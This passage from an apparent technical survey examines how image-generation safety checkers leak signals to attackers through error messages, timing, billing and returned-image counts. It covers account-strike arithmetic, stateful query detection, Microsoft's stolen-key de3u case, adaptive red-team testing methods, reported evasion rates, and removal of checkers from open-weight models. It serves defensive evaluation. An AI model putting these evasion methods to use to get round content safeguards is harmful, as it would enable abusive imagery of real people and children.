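- Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against people it accuses of abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, describes an error for a refused prompt and a different marker for filtered output. A successful reply also includes the rewritten prompt that the service actually used.
- Google Cloud publishes a table that matches each refusal code to a category and shows whether the filter acted on the prompt or the image.
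- According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, the service returns reason codes by default, and developers can also ask for rounded scores.
- OpenAI's error message in *API Issue* named both the category and the stage.

Developers need details about the checker's decisions to fix their applications, and they can hide these details from their own users. However, an attacker can open a developer account too.

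Vague replies also make a service harder to audit. When Yang and colleagues tested image editors, Alibaba's hosted editor kept returning "Error code: 404" for some requests. They could not determine what caused these errors, so they counted them as blocks.

### Delay, price and missing pictures

Even if every refusal uses the same message, its timing can reveal which filter blocked the request. A refusal within a second almost certainly came from the prompt filter, because the output checker has to wait for the finished picture. The operator can hide this difference by holding early refusals until a picture would normally be ready, which does not delay successful requests.

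Response times make a cascade of checkers harder to disguise. If GPT-4o checks only the images that SafeVision refers to it, an image that arrives late must have been a doubtful case, which a plain "allowed" would not reveal. *Time Will Tell* (2024) showed that an observer can infer a language model's classification results from timing and the lengths of its inputs and outputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier method that used only processing time to craft images that fool a classifier.

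To remove the signal, the operator would have to delay every image by as long as the slow stage takes. That delay is about five seconds with GPT-4o and 0.4 seconds with Llama Guard 3, which is a reason to prefer a faster second stage.

Billing can also reveal which layer blocked a request, if a service charges for blocked outputs but not for blocked prompts. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a forum thread about Google's video generator, a developer asked whether Google charges for either, because the documentation did not explain it. Another developer, in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, posted an error message in which Google promised not to charge for blocked images. This policy is fairer to people whose requests the service wrongly refuses, but it also makes an attacker's failed attempts free.

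When a user requests several pictures, the number returned can give an attacker something close to a score. In *API Issue*, a developer noted that OpenAI's service sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without explaining why. If three of six are missing, the attacker can infer that the checker blocks roughly half the images from that prompt. Refusing the whole batch whenever one image is blocked would hide the count, but if the checker wrongly blocks 2% of harmless images and its errors are independent, about 11% of harmless six-picture requests would fail.

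### Strikes and new accounts

An operator can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the service refuses all the others, and an account closes after $k$ refusals. The attacker fails only if the first $k$ attempts all fail, so the chance of success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.1$ and $k=3$, this is 27%. If the attacker can open $m$ accounts, the exponent becomes $km$.

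| Success per attempt | Refusals allowed | One account | Five accounts | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 3 | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 40% | 63% |

When $p$ is small, the result is close to $kmp$, so making the checker ten times harder to evade helps about as much as cutting the number of accounts to a tenth. With a limit of three refusals per account, an attacker needs an average of 3.7 accounts when $p$ is 10%, and 34 when it is 1%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better.

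The formula also assumes that every failure is a refusal. In practice, many attempts produce a harmless picture, which costs the attacker nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and ends in a refusal with probability $r$, the chance of success before the account closes is

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{r+s}\right)^k$$

At the rates OpenAI reported for the larger Images 2.5 model, 1.09% violating and 21.9% blocked, an attacker with three strikes would have a 13.6% chance of getting a violating image before the third block. The simple formula gives only 3.2% when 1.09% is used as the rate.

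Innocent users also get strikes. With a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 harmless pictures has an 8% chance of at least three refusals, and someone who makes 1,000 is almost certain to get that many. Strikes therefore need to expire. If an account is closed only after three refusals on the same day, a person who makes ten harmless pictures a day has about a 4% chance of losing it within a year.

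Even that is too harsh for people whose subjects often cause false alarms. A swimwear designer with a 20% false alarm rate would have a 32% chance of losing the account on the first day. A safer rule would count only refusals with very high scores and require a person to look at the pictures before an account is closed.

### Comparing a request with earlier ones

A strike rule counts refusals, but an attack can also show up as a series of similar requests. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of this kind for altered images. It stores an embedding of every image that a user submits. For each new image $x$ it finds the 50 most similar stored images $x_i$ and calculates the average distance

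$$d(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert_2$$

where $E$ is an encoder that the team trained to give altered copies of a picture nearly the same embedding. If the distance falls below a threshold, the service closes the account.

The team measured how many accounts an attacker would need. Two standard attacks always succeeded in the end, but they triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections for each image that fooled the classifier. The team's best attack on its own detector succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, so an attacker would need about 97 accounts per image.

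Closing an account also reveals to the attacker which request was too similar. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at certain request counts, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker then can't identify the exact request, gets at most 10% more requests, and still needs about 88 accounts.

These results come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and the 0.1% false alarm rate assumes that users submit unrelated images. Even at that rate, a user who submitted 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Real requests are often similar, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. The problem is worse in image generation, because people commonly adjust one picture many times. An operator could reduce false alarms by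 comparing only requests that follow a refusal, or by watching for accounts whose images keep scoring close to the threshold.

Chen and colleagues also note that their detector cannot stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. Most people who misuse a generator fit that description, since they usually want a kind of picture and can vary the scene freely. The method is therefore better suited to screening uploads than generated images. It may also help protect a secret checker from being copied, since *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that attempts to copy a model often involve very similar queries.

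Later systems tried to avoid relying on accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the earlier detector as vulnerable to an attacker with many accounts. Blacklight instead compares each image with fingerprints of images from all users and rejects those that are too similar. Its developers reported that no attack succeeded. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then raised attack success against Blacklight and three similar defences from close to zero to almost 100%, using only ordinary queries. They attribute the weakness to information leaked by the defences' rejections and bans. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that systems that compare single requests have the same vulnerability and also raise unexpected false alarms on harmless requests.

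Research on text services raises a further problem with linking requests, since attackers can use several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that many defences struggle to detect misuse spread over many requests, although those that track a user's history showed promise. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 91 tasks against attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and send them from accounts that the service cannot connect. Each defence was allowed to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests similar to the attacker's, and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests. An attacker who learned from the allow-or-block replies succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed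 a fixed plan.

An image checker has an easier task because a forbidden picture is harmful in itself, so the checker can recognise it without knowing who asked for it. But the finding about accounts still applies. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new identity.

### What providers do about accounts

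According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure uses classifiers to check prompts and outputs, and a second system to measure how often a customer's requests are harmful and how severe the harm is. Authorised employees may then review the flagged material. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before a suspension. Customers also have to give an accurate name, location and contact details.

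OpenAI is much stricter about sexual images of children. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company bans anyone who tries to generate or upload such material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these cases. When the person is using another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, and it bans developers who don't deal with a persistent problem. Its investigators also look for banned people who return with new accounts.

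OpenAI counted 75,027 reports to the center in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. These figures include uploads, and the same person or picture can appear in several reports, so they don't measure the number of offenders or generated images.

Some measures make accounts easier to trace. OpenAI requires developers to complete a step in their organisation settings before using its GPT Image models, according to its *Image generation* guide. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to link every upload to a user and send that user's identifier with their requests. Without an identifier, a refusal counts against the whole app, and a banned person can return through another account unnoticed.

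### Microsoft's case over stolen access

Account rules fail when an attacker uses someone else's account. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were making prohibited images with its customers' API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer's software to the service. Microsoft's complaint alleges that a group stole keys from several companies and built a tool, de3u, that let others use the keys without writing code. It also alleges that users made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

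The de3u tool is an example of how refusals help attackers. Microsoft alleges that de3u reported when Azure had rejected a prompt for violating its content policy, and that the server behind it logged the filter's results. The tool also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts. Microsoft claims that these features and the stolen access let the group work out how to get around its safeguards. A strike rule would have punished the customers whose keys the group had stolen, and the tool's users could have switched to another stolen key.

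Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), reports that a judge authorised the seizure of a website Microsoft called instrumental to the scheme. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing criminal referrals.

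Microsoft considers the case a strong deterrent because members of the group began blaming one another after the court unsealed the filings. This shows the lawsuit disrupted the group, but it is weak evidence that fewer people now abuse image services. Microsoft also took about five months to sue after discovering the abuse, even with stolen keys as evidence. Someone who only rewords prompts on their own account has stolen nothing, so a provider will probably do no more than close the account.

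### Stored requests and identity checks

Detecting patterns requires keeping records of all users, including innocent ones. Microsoft stores Azure prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. Its reviewers can open only flagged material, and those who handle data from the European Economic Area work there. OpenAI likewise says that people review content only after a classifier flags possible abuse. But false alarms can still expose private pictures. If a service screens a million images a day, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones and sends every flag to a reviewer, reviewers will see nearly 10,000 harmless images a day.

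Chen and colleagues reduce the exposure by storing an embedding of 256 numbers for each image instead of the image itself. They calculate that a 100-hour history would take only about 5.5 gigabytes, even for a user who submitted the maximum number of requests allowed by Google's image service. Storing embeddings is better than keeping pictures, but embeddings are not anonymous, because they have to preserve what a picture shows for the comparison to work. A store like Blacklight's also compares them with everyone else's images.

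Companies that handle confidential material can apply to have Azure's abuse monitoring turned off. Once it is off, Microsoft stores none of their prompts or outputs. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI described a similar exception for a filter that compares uploads with fingerprints of images reported to the center's Take It Down programme. These exceptions protect the privacy of patients and clients, but they also make the exempt accounts more attractive for attackers to steal.

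Identity checks make new accounts more expensive, which the strike arithmetic shows is necessary. They also exclude people who lack the right documents or a bank card, and they attach a real name to every request. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. An operator could limit these harms by asking for identification only after several high-confidence refusals, or when a customer wants permission for something sensitive, such as medical nudity.

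### The dispute over secrecy

Hiding the score, layer and timing can slow an attacker down by removing shortcuts and making each attempt less informative. But it also hurts people whose requests the service wrongly refuses. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer asked for a close-up of a man with short brown hair in a sharp suit. Google's service filtered out every image and returned a support code with the advice to rephrase.

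Telling users why a request was refused is of limited use if they can't challenge the decision. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a user had prompted for a fashion photograph of a woman wrapped in transparent film. OpenAI refused with an error message that cited sexual content and referred the user to its help site, where the user reported finding no way to appeal. The refusal may have been correct, since the prompt could well have produced a nude picture.

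Rando and colleagues argued for openness after they reverse-engineered the Stable Diffusion filter in 2022. Because the filter's concepts were hidden, people building applications could not tell that it ignored violence, and so had no reason to add a check for it. The team also warned that hidden concepts could be used for censorship. They recommended documenting safety measures openly, keeping a public list of known failures, and giving outsiders a contact for reporting new ones. Hiding the concepts had provided little protection, and the team later learned that a list of them was already in an obscure public repository.

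That filter ran on users' own computers, where anyone could test it as often as they liked. A hosted service can count attempts and close accounts, so hiding details delays attackers longer there. A score for each image helps an attacker search, because it shows whether the last attempt came closer to passing. The operator can still publish the categories the checker covers and its error rates for each group of images, since these don't show an attacker's progress.

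A delayed review is a reasonable compromise for users whose requests are wrongly refused. The service could immediately give the broad category of the refusal and let the user ask a person to look at the picture, with an answer the next day. A legitimate user would get a reason and perhaps the picture, while an attacker would get one slow answer and draw a reviewer's attention to the account. Appeals would also give the operator labelled examples of harmless pictures that the checker wrongly blocks, which the developers need for retraining.

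## Testing the hardened checker against an attacker who adapts

Labelled appeals show an operator where the checker fails well-meaning users. To find out whether it stops a determined attacker, the operator needs testers who know how the system works to attack it. Replaying a collection of known attacks is a poor substitute. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested defences for language models and found that those reported to stop nearly all attacks in public collections were often among the easiest to break.

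### Stating the claim

The test needs a specific claim that puts numbers on the threat model. For a hosted generator, the attacker might be a user who knows which checks the service runs, sees only whether a picture arrives, and can send up to 100 requests. A campaign is everything one attacker does from the first request until they succeed or run out of attempts. The claim might then be that fewer than 5% of campaigns produce a picture that breaks the sexual-content policy, while the service blocks at most 1% of harmless requests. Without the limit on blocked harmless requests, a service that refused everything would pass.

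In OpenAI's test of the larger Images 2.5 model, 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to a violating image. If attempts were independent and no account rule stopped the user, someone who sent 100 such prompts would have about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one violating image.

The claim should assume only those limits on an attacker that the operator can enforce. A service can cap each account at 100 requests, but it can't control how long an attacker computes on their own machines. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. They also advise giving human testers the details of every defence in the system.

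The operator should write down the claim being tested, the number of campaigns and the pass mark before testing starts, then leave the system unchanged until testing ends. If the operator patches a weakness partway through, the results of earlier campaigns apply only to the old version, and the testers need another chance to adapt to the new one.

### Counting evasions

An evasion counts only if the user receives the picture and people applying the written policy agree that the picture breaks it. Counting every prompt that gets past the filters would exaggerate the danger, because disguised prompts often produce harmless pictures, as they did in tests by Jin and colleagues.

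Automatic judges are useful for sorting pictures but not for the final count. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which tests a safety add-on for image generators, warns that Q16 may overstate the share of unsafe pictures by flagging borderline safe ones. Adaptive attacks worsen the problem, because a search guided by an automatic judge can fool the judge instead of the checker. Nasr and colleagues inspected all their successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

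Judges can also distort a comparison between the old checker and the hardened one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its errors lean in different directions, one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Hardening changes which pictures get through, so the judge's errors may change with it. The people who label the pictures should therefore not know which checker let each one pass.

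The number of tries behind each "success" matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that gave one attack a single try per request and another the best of 392. An attempt with a 1% chance of working succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison heavily favoured the second attack. They also sent 160 plain requests to a language model 50 times each, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An operator's test should include repeated plain requests like these, to show how much the attacks add.

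### Attacking the whole system

The headline figure has to be measured on the complete pipeline, with the prompt filter, the generator, any in-generation check, the output checker and the account rules all running. Failure rates for separate parts cannot just be multiplied, because a prompt disguised to pass the filter may also confuse the generator, and checkers that share an encoder can fail on the same picture.

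Carlini and colleagues recommend giving the attacker access to the full defence, which for a platform that screens uploads includes the resizing before the checker. Croce and colleagues tested robustness with attacks that altered images at 224 by 224 pixels, the size the encoder receives. A platform would still need to test changes made to full-sized uploads, because shrinking the image could weaken them or, if the attacker plans for it, leave them intact.

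Testers can then switch off one layer at a time to find out where the protection comes from. If the evasion rate hardly changes without the second detector, that detector may be adding false alarms without adding protection. These runs help with diagnosis, but only tests of the complete system can support a claim about its robustness.

### Checking that the attack works

When an attack fails, either the checker is robust or the attack is faulty. The multi-resolution defence seemed strong for the second reason, because it masked the gradient, the slope that attacks such as PGD follow. Carlini and colleagues describe several checks that can expose a faulty attack:

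- Success must reach 100% with an unlimited budget, since an attacker who can change every pixel freely can turn any picture into a plain grey square.
- Doubling the number of steps must not help much. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- Attacks that only send queries must not beat attacks that use the gradient, because the gradient attacker has all the same information and more.
- A larger budget must never lower the success rate, and random noise must not find failures that the attack missed.

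*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), which proposes a training method for image classifiers, gives a worked example. The table shows the remaining accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 8/255 | 76.81% |
| 40 gradient steps | 8/255 | 44.83% |
| Images made to fool a different model | 8/255 | 70.13% |
| 40 gradient steps | 16/255 | 26.59% |
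| 40 gradient steps | 32/255 | 14.66% |
| 40 gradient steps | 64/255 | 8.12% |
| 40 gradient steps | Unlimited | 0% |

More steps and larger budgets lowered accuracy, and the attacker with full access did better than the one working from a different model. The researchers also tried 100,000 random changes on images that had survived the 40-step attack, and none fooled the classifier. A defence with a masked gradient can fail these checks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a published defence that still classified some images correctly when the attack had no limit, a sign that the attack was broken.

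In the unlimited-budget check, the attack can turn an unsafe picture into a grey square, which the checker is right to pass. The run therefore tests only whether the attack can change the checker's verdicts, and none of its successes count as evasions.

Croce and colleagues ran all three main checks on their adversarially trained encoders and found no sign of a faulty attack. The attack caused further failures only when they raised the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 under a limit on total change, which lowered robust accuracy from 66.7% to 65.6%.

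These checks do not fully cover the detector of sexual content. The team ran them on the task of deciding which of two images looks more like a third. It published the budget check for the encoder trained with TeCoA, but its best detector used one trained with FARE. An operator who adopts that detector should repeat the checks on it and include an attacker who knows the stored images.

Attackers who write prompts have no gradient to follow, but similar checks apply. Testers can plot the share of successful campaigns against the number of requests. If the curve is still rising at request 100, the result applies only while the operator enforces a limit of 100 requests. When a system adds randomness, as SC-Pro does, testers should first fix the random values and confirm that the attack works, then restore the randomness.

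Testers who know everything about the checker should also do at least as well as those who see only refusals, and it is a warning sign if they don't. Nasr and colleagues found such a sign in a selection of their language-model tests, where an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human testers with limited information collectively succeeded every time. The search alone would have missed nearly a third of the failures, so an operator needs both human and automated testers.

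Passing every check on Carlini and colleagues' list does not prove that a checker is robust. They call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it without thinking about the particular defence.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the testers find no evasions. If the true rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1% and 300 attempts, that is 4.9%, so a checker that lets through one attempt in a hundred would still produce a clean result about one time in twenty. Solving for the rate at which this chance is 5% gives

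$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent attempts, no evasions | Rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

On a service where people ask for forbidden pictures 10,000 times a day, a 1% evasion rate would still mean 100 evasions daily. A test that finds a few evasions is useful, but each one raises the upper limit on the likely evasion rate. With three evasions in 300 attempts, the rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

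Most tests have fewer independent attempts than their size suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for prompts that come in families, such as rewordings of one template:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 300 prompts in families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the test gives about as much information as 158 independent prompts, and the possible rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the families for the final figure. The same problem arises when testers generate several pictures from each prompt.

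According to Kaur, a tester who sends 100 requests and bases each on the last reply has run only one trial, because the requests depend on each other. Showing that fewer than 5% of campaigns succeed therefore takes 59 campaigns in which no attack succeeds, each started afresh with a different tester or random seed. At 100 requests each, that is 5,900 pictures, which would cost about $240 to $2,100 at the prices The Next Web reported for Images 2.0. The testers' time would probably cost more. Showing that fewer than 1% succeed would take 300 such campaigns.

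Campaigns that find no way past the checker also mean little if the testers could not have beaten a weak one. The old, unhardened checker is a convenient control. Suppose the testers get past it in 90% of campaigns and would get past a strong checker in 10%. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a strong checker as against a weak one, and two failures in a row are 81 times as likely. If the testers would instead beat the strong checker 85% of the time, one failure is only 1.5 times as likely, and even five in a row are weaker evidence than a single failure in the first case. The same testers have to attack both checkers, with the same number of requests.

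Showing that a new checker fails less often than the old one takes more test prompts than showing that its failure rate is below a set limit. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 independent prompts for each version of a system. A few hundred prompts are often enough to show that the new checker's failure rate is low, but too few to show that it has improved.

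### Whether adaptive attackers still succeed

Attackers who adapt get past most of the systems that researchers have tested. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, got past three output checkers in roughly 19% to 100% of cases, with about one to ten queries on average and without access to the checkers' internals. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, reported an average success rate of 85.6% against layered defences, across 14 image generators and 17 safety modules. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

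These studies suggest that a checker will perform poorly if an operator installs it unchanged, but they are weaker evidence about a hardened one. Shi and colleagues attacked each checker separately, as its developers distribute it, and did not test live services. Their attack applies only to generators that accept a picture as input. They counted a delivered picture as a success when an automatic score showed that it resembled the attacker's target, so the share that people would judge to break a policy could differ. The 85.6% is an average over many combinations, and the best-defended ones may have done much better.

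None of the three studies shows how an attacker would fare against several detectors retrained on altered images and combined with an OR-rule, on a service that closes accounts after repeated refusals. Account limits could matter a great deal. A limit of three refusals would not stop an attack that needs one query, but it would stop one that needs ten, unless the attacker has several accounts.

Developers' own tests of their defences give mixed results. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), Meta found that pixel changes of up to 8/255 raised Llama Guard 3 Vision's misclassification rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes a defence that works on the prompt's embedding. When its developers adapted an attack to it, the share of unsafe pictures rose only from 6.25% to 9.13%. This is encouraging, but the attack could have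 been weak, so the result needs the sanity checks above.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that tried to make language models reveal secrets the researchers had planted. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but an output filter written in ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter had the advantage of guarding known secrets. An image checker has to judge new pictures, so this result is little evidence of how robust one can become.

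### Results for each hardening measure

The table lists the most demanding test of each measure. Where it says "untested", none of the studies behind that row ran the test.

| Measure | Claim | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on generated images | Verdicts survive small pixel changes | Standard attacks on PerspectiveVision, budget 0.01 | At least 88% of correct verdicts survived each attack. Untested: adaptive attacks and sanity checks |
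| Augmentation | The checker copes with recolouring, blur and noise | None on a retrained moderator | Untested |
| Adversarial training | The checker catches altered uploads | Attacker knows the R-CLIP encoder but not the stored images, budget 8/255 | Caught 75.0%, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP. Untested: attacker who has the stored images |
| OR-rule | An attacker has to fool every detector | Separate attacks on R-CLIP and LAION's detector | Caught 91.0%, but blocked 10.4% of unaltered safe images. Untested: one attack on both with full knowledge |
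| Vision-language moderator | A larger model is harder to fool | Pixel changes against Llama Guard 3 Vision, budget 8/255 | Misclassified harmful content rose from 21% to 70%. Untested: the same model with a hardened encoder |
| Scanning tiles | The checker catches small unsafe details | Ordinary pictures only | Untested against any attacker |
| Averaging altered copies | Pixel attacks fail without retraining | Adaptive attack on the multi-resolution classifier | Robust accuracy fell from 61.8% to 11.3%. Untested on a content checker |
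| Checking similar requests | Tuned prompts stop working after small disturbances | Prompt attack adapted to SC-Pro | Prompts getting through rose from 18.33% to 59.80% |
| Prompt-side defence | The generator makes fewer unsafe pictures | Attack adapted to *PromptSafe* | Unsafe share rose from 6.25% to 9.13% |
| In-generation check | A probe spots unsafe pictures early | Attack on the latent, adapted to Han and Lee's probe | Misses rose from 4% to 17%. Untested: prompts written to fool the probe |
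| Several layers together | An attacker has to beat them all | Attack by Xie and colleagues on 14 generators | 85.6% average success. Untested: retrained layers with account limits |
| Stricter thresholds | Fewer evasions, at a known cost in blocked images | Error rates at fixed thresholds | Untested: attacker who adapts to the new threshold |
| Plain refusals and account limits | Attackers run out of attempts | Adaptive attacks on detectors of similar queries, for general image classifiers | Success rose from near zero to almost 100%. Untested: account closures on an image generator |

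## When users can run the model without the checker

In the tests so far, an attacker had to get past the checker. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer can leave the checker out.

### Why the checker comes off

In Stable Diffusion, the checker is a separate network, and neither the generator nor the decoder uses its output. A program that skips the checker therefore returns the same image as one whose checker allowed it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which examines how developers' choices affect misuse, says that people who downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.0 could trivially disable its classifier. Checks that run during generation, such as IGD, Wukong and FlowGuard, are just as easy to remove because each adds a classifier alongside the generator.

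Even a checker that withstands every known attack offers no protection if the user runs the model without it. In the earlier test of image editors, Alibaba's Qwen editor blocked some unsafe instructions when it ran as a hosted service, but none when the researchers ran it themselves.

How much hardening matters overall depends on where people make unsafe images. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that go through a service with a checker, and let $m$ be the checker's miss rate. If the remaining attempts face no checker, the share that succeeds is

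$$q\,m + (1-q)$$

Suppose hardening lowers the miss rate from $m$ to $m'$, and a share $d$ of the people it newly stops switch to a model without a checker. The share of successful attempts then falls by

$$q\,(m-m')\,(1-d)$$

If hardening cuts a checker's miss rate from 40% to 10%, the effect on the overall success rate depends on the share of attempts that go through checked services ($q$) and the share of blocked people who switch to an unchecked model ($d$). With $q$ at 90% and $d$ at 10%, the success rate falls by 24 percentage points. With $q$ at 10% and $d$ at 90%, it falls by 0.3 points. People who think hardening achieves little expect a low $q$ and a high $d$, and people who favour it expect the reverse.

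### Evidence that abuse has moved to open models

The strongest evidence for the sceptics concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source systems remain the "tool of choice" for the people who make them, because the models run locally and have no meaningful moderation. Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud services, which might keep records that identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use them. For this group $q$ is close to zero, and a better checker on a hosted service would change very little.

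The Internet Watch Foundation's counts can't be used to estimate how common each tool is, because much of the material is on private devices and encrypted networks that its analysts cannot see. Its count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, when open-source video models became much more available. But the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports.

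*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied sexual images of adults on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people request fake nudes of real people. Of the 24,105 such images and videos collected over 41 days in early 2026, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. A commercial detector estimated that about 42% of the fully generated images came from the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% from Flux, another open-weight model. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, Alibaba's open-weight video model.

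These shares are uncertain because they depend on the detector's best guess for each item. They also leave out 2,363 photographs in which someone had replaced only the clothing, because the detector often mistakes those for real photographs. Undressing apps sell this kind of edit, so the figures probably understate the role of apps. The board also attracts people who know how to run models and enjoy showing what they can do.

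*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. People on 4chan exchanged models and instructions, while many Reddit posts advertised ready-made services. Reddit also had links to 54 commercial undressing apps. The model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times there and only 18 times on Reddit. The tools a study finds therefore depend heavily on the forum it samples.

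### Evidence that hosted services and apps still matter

Hosted services with weak safeguards can produce abusive images on a very large scale. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used the image editor in xAI's Grok to sexualise photographs of real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That estimate averages over 11,000 an hour, more than the cited peak, so the two counts must use different methods or definitions. The 3 million estimate is far above the 24,105 items from the 4chan board, although that study counted only what people posted, not everything they generated.

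Grok could not have attracted so many people who wanted such pictures if most of them had already been running their own models. The episode suggests that many will use whatever service is most convenient, and some of them would probably give up if it refused. The number who would give up is unknown, because nobody tracked the users Grok later turned away.

Demand for undressing websites is further evidence of this. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most-visited undressing sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026. Many visitors probably come back, so the number of people is smaller. Users upload a photograph and don't need to install anything.

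Some of these sites run open models. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. These sites fall between the two positions, since the model is open but the user still depends on somebody else's server. The user cannot remove a checker from that server, but the operator can and has a commercial reason to. In the audit, none of the ten sites rejected an AI-generated picture of a woman because of its content, and eight began undressing her without requiring payment.

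Developers of carelessly built apps, unlike the operators of sites that sell undressing, might well accept a good checker if the model came with one or the store required it. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could produce deepfake nudes, though the apps present themselves as harmless fun.

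Default protection is also scarce on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, whose Spaces let visitors run a model in the browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that only 3% of audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. In its tests, seven of the site's nine highest-ranked image editors undressed an AI-generated picture of a person in response to one plain request. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

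Of the requests that AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody. Users made these requests on a public website, where a checker could have stopped the results, but none was in place. A simple classifier on every Space would probably prevent more abuse than a very robust one on a few.

None of these studies measures $q$ or $d$ directly, but together they suggest that both vary a great deal between groups. Offenders who avoid surveillance already run their own models, while people who want a quick picture of a classmate or a celebrity tend to use a website or an app. Hardening a hosted checker mostly affects the second group.

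### Whether friction helps

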